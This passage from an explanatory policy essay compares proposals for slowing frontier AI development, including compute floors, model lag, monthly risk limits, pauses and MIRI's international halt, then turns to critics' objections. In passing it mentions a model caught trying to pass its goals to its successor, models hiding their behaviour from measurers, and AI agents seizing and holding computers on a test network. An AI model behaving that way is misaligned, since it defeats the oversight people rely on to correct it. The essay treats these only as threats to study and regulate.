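2. **Compute floors.** At least 70% of compute serves customers and at least 25% goes to safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
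3. **Model lag.** Companies may use AI for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. **Risk limit.** Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company has to keep it below 1% a month.

Auditors could enforce the first three without knowing how a catastrophe would happen, because they would only check what the chips are doing or which models the researchers are using.

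A compute floor would require AI companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research. The main difficulty is telling safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code, so a company that secretly used this compute to improve capabilities would be giving that work to its competitors. The minimum could start at about 5% and rise to 25% if the system worked.

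The slowdown would be smaller than the cut in compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so a company that cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 10% would still advance at about 45% of its former speed. Fixed compute shares would also add most of the extra time at lower levels of capability, but a delay is most valuable near the end, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

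The model lag suits the argument from pace best, because it slows progress a lot only if the argument is right. Using older models will barely slow a company down if AI contributes little to AI research, but if AI does most of the research and is improving quickly, a model from nine months ago will be far behind and progress will slow a lot. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming therefore have little to lose by accepting the rule. Companies would also tend to release models to the public before using them to build their successors, which would give outsiders months to find faults. The delay still has to be useful, though, and in Gan's model a rule like this increases the danger if safety research achieves nothing.

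The AI Futures Project thinks the risk limit would be the best of the four if assessors estimated risk well, because companies would slow down only when that made people safer. A company that caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model, not just to train the next one more slowly. But the assessors would need threat models to estimate the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate it reliably. Companies would also press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

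A limit of 1% a month is much less strict than the limit for aircraft. The US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly chance is about 14,000 times that per hour, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

The AI Futures Project chose a monthly risk limit of 1% per company by assuming that regulation could cut the total risk from 75% to about 40%, and dividing that 40% among three companies. If each company reaches its limit every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. If slowing down stretches the period to 30 months, the total is about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the delay grew.

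### A pause

A pause is the easiest of these restrictions to check, because auditors only have to confirm that every working chip is serving customers. Companies could still use the pause to prepare for the next round of training, for example by stockpiling data.

The simplest pause would also stop companies from using compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt this research, but says it would be hard to distinguish from capability research. Extra time makes people safer mainly because they can use it for safety work, so a pause that is easy to enforce may achieve little. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the simplest pause as a stopgap until another rule is ready.

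A pause prompted by a specific problem has a much clearer end point. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company that pauses for that reason can resume once it has found and fixed what went wrong.

### An international halt

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with a cluster of AI chips worth more than about $500,000 would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Governments would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable, since better methods would let developers do more with less compute. People could keep using existing models, and companies could develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

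Scher and colleagues give three reasons why governments should set such low limits and stop well before AI becomes dangerous. First, nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities. Second, once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as the training of new ones. Third, AI chips are spreading, so monitoring gets harder the longer governments wait.

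This is a good reason to leave a margin of safety, but it doesn't show how large the margin should be. The same premises could support a ban above 10^22 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would ban new models trained with less compute than some already in wide use. Scher and colleagues answer that methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained with 10^24 operations may be much more capable by then.

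The proposal depends on a threat model as well as on unpredictability. Scher and colleagues believe that developers don't know how to give advanced AI the goals they intend, and that such AI could permanently disempower humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Without those claims, unpredictability would hardly justify a halt that could last for decades. They also acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the US lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and giving governments powers they could abuse.

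MIRI's summary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes building an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI, from using it to halt development. Building the switch is easier to justify without a threat model, because the case for it requires only a reasonable chance that governments will want to stop AI later. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also favours being able to restrain AI, but accepts that people may find reasons against the restrictions actually available.

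| Policy | Trigger | What ends it | What someone must measure | Loss if the fear is wrong | Works without a threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and evaluators | Being a leading developer | Can be permanent | Whether companies do what they say | Small | Yes |
| Resilience | None needed | Can be permanent | Weak points in society's defences | Small, and much of it is useful anyway | Yes, for general measures |
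| Capability threshold | An ability shown in tests | Adequate safeguards | The ability and its link to a harm | Small if few models cross it | No |
| Compute threshold | Training operations | A change in the law | Compute used in training | Depends on what the rule requires | Yes, but only as a trigger |
| Regulation by company | Research spending | Spending below the limit | Spending | Depends on what the rule requires | Yes, but only as a trigger |
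| Compute floors | A date or stage of automation | The regulator's decision | How companies use their chips | Slower progress | Yes, but the percentages are hard to justify |
| Model lag | A date or stage of automation | The regulator's decision | Which models do AI research | Small if AI does little research | Yes |
| Risk limit | Estimated risk of 1% a month | A lower estimate | The probability of catastrophe | Small if the estimates are accurate | No |
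| Pause | A government decision | Better rules, or a fixed fault | Whether any chips are training models | Better AI arrives later | Only if it is short |
| International halt | An agreement between governments | A long record of success in alignment | AI chips and research worldwide | Possibly decades of benefits | No |

### No clear target and no end

Critics have a strong objection to the stricter policies, which is that a regulator can't know what to restrict or when to lift the restriction if nobody can say what the danger is. The biologists at Asilomar could resume most of their work because they had named a danger and could guard against it, but a company that has to slow down because AI is advancing too fast has no specific problem to fix.

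Under the argument from pace, a government can target whatever makes progress so fast, such as the compute used for capability research or the use of AI to do that research. If the restriction worked, that would show that progress had slowed, but not that anyone was safer. People who favour restriction have suggested several ways to decide when it should end.

A law restricting AI can include a review date, on which it expires unless legislators renew it. This limits the harm if the law is a mistake and gives researchers a deadline. The biologists' 1974 letter did something similar by calling for a conference early the following year. But legislators would still need criteria for deciding whether to renew the law. If AI is still advancing quickly, people who supported the law for that reason will want to renew it every time. Automatic expiry puts the burden of proof on the law's supporters,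 whereas automatic renewal would put it on the AI companies.

Another policy is to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer can go ahead once it convinces the regulator. This gives developers a goal, and the case is written by the people who know the model best. But the developer has to list the ways the model could cause harm, so a safety case needs threat models and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

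The draft international agreement has a similar gap. Its possible conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, so a group of determined sceptics might block a consensus indefinitely.

The regulator could also keep adjusting the restriction, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. The AI Futures Project would have the government regularly measure capabilities and change the compute floors in response. But these measurements would show only how fast AI was advancing. To relax the limit safely, the regulator would also need evidence about danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume it has an estimate of the danger from the start.

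Supporters of the argument from pace could give a better answer, because their premise implies that the restriction should end when control catches up with capability, for example when fewer harmful actions get past supervisors even as models improve. This works only if supporters agree on the measurement in advance and the models can't hide what they are doing from the people taking the measurement.

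### Motives, cartels and China

Many of the objections in 2026 were about the people calling for a slowdown. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told AI companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He said demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. Senator John Cornyn agreed that developers were free to slow down, but said their competitors wouldn't.

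The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that it is irrational for any leading company to continue capability research, even if no other company stops, and that if one stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz was not yet ready to agree with Irving.

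If Irving is right, companies should do what Sacks suggests without waiting for a law. They have already shown some restraint on their own, as when OpenAI dropped its October release. The Times of Israel also reports that Altman said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. So Sacks has a good reply to any company that says it can do nothing until Congress acts. But this isn't a good argument against legislation, because a company that chooses to slow down doesn't slow its rivals.

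Other critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called their plan to coordinate "a cartel by any other name". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said nobody the companies know should regulate them, and critics question Anthropic's ties to METR. When Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown earlier, in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race.

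A selfish motive doesn't make a danger less real, but it is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, they save money on research and their customers get worse products. Hammond proposes a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies can share safety practices, fund independent evaluators and coordinate delays. This exemption wouldn't let them fix prices, but they could still use the delays to avoid competing, so a government should decide when a delay is necessary.

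Some of the proposals would do little to help a cartel. Cartels raise prices by selling less, whereas the AI Futures Project's compute floors would make companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers. A rule triggered by $1 billion in spending would exempt start-ups. Sacks also accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in many US states. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

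Competition with China is a more serious obstacle. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The two governments can still cooperate on narrower questions. They agreed in 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, and Amodei mentions White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

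The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would still be worthwhile because Chinese companies, which make much of their progress by learning from American models and algorithms, would slow down too. American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft, which might even increase the US lead, and they could speed up again if China came close. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times.

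A slowdown of several years would need an agreement with China, because the US lead is too short for the United States to slow down that long alone. Export controls might help the United States slow down alone, but they could make an agreement harder, since Beijing already describes calls for a slowdown as part of a "Cold War playbook". These problems don't apply to evaluators or resilience measures, which would hardly slow companies down.

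### One regulator, three arguments

Suppose a regulator has to decide what to do about a company that wants to train a new AI model with ten times as much compute as its last one, use it for AI research, and then let anyone download it.

Suppose the regulator accepts only the argument from pace. She thinks capability is growing faster than control but has no idea what could go wrong or how bad it would be. She can justify making the company admit evaluators, who plant harmful actions and count how many its supervisors miss. She can probably also justify barring the company from using the model for AI research during the model's first nine months, because this rule would do little harm if AI weren't speeding up the research. She would lift the rule once the supervisors were keeping up with each new model. But she can't justify a ban on training the model, because she has nothing definite to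 weigh against what the public would lose.

Now suppose she accepts only the argument from option value. She doesn't know whether control is falling behind, but she thinks a mistake might be irreversible and that researchers will soon know more. She also needs a rough estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be. She lets the company train the model and offer it on its own servers, with strict limits on what it can do, because that step is probably reversible. She forbids downloads, which aren't reversible, until researchers finish a set of tests.

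Finally, suppose she is convinced only that AI agents could take over many computers and keep control of them. She has the company release the model's agents on a sealed network of a thousand machines while security staff try to remove them. If the agents still control any machines after two days, the company has to keep the model isolated until it has better safeguards. The rule ends when defenders can reliably clear the network. She also has good reason to spend public money on fixing software flaws.

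The tenfold increase in compute doesn't matter under this last rule. The regulator would approve a model that doubled the speed of AI research, as long as its agents couldn't keep control of the network. She would then have to test its successor. If new models arrived faster than her staff could test them, she would also need to limit the pace.
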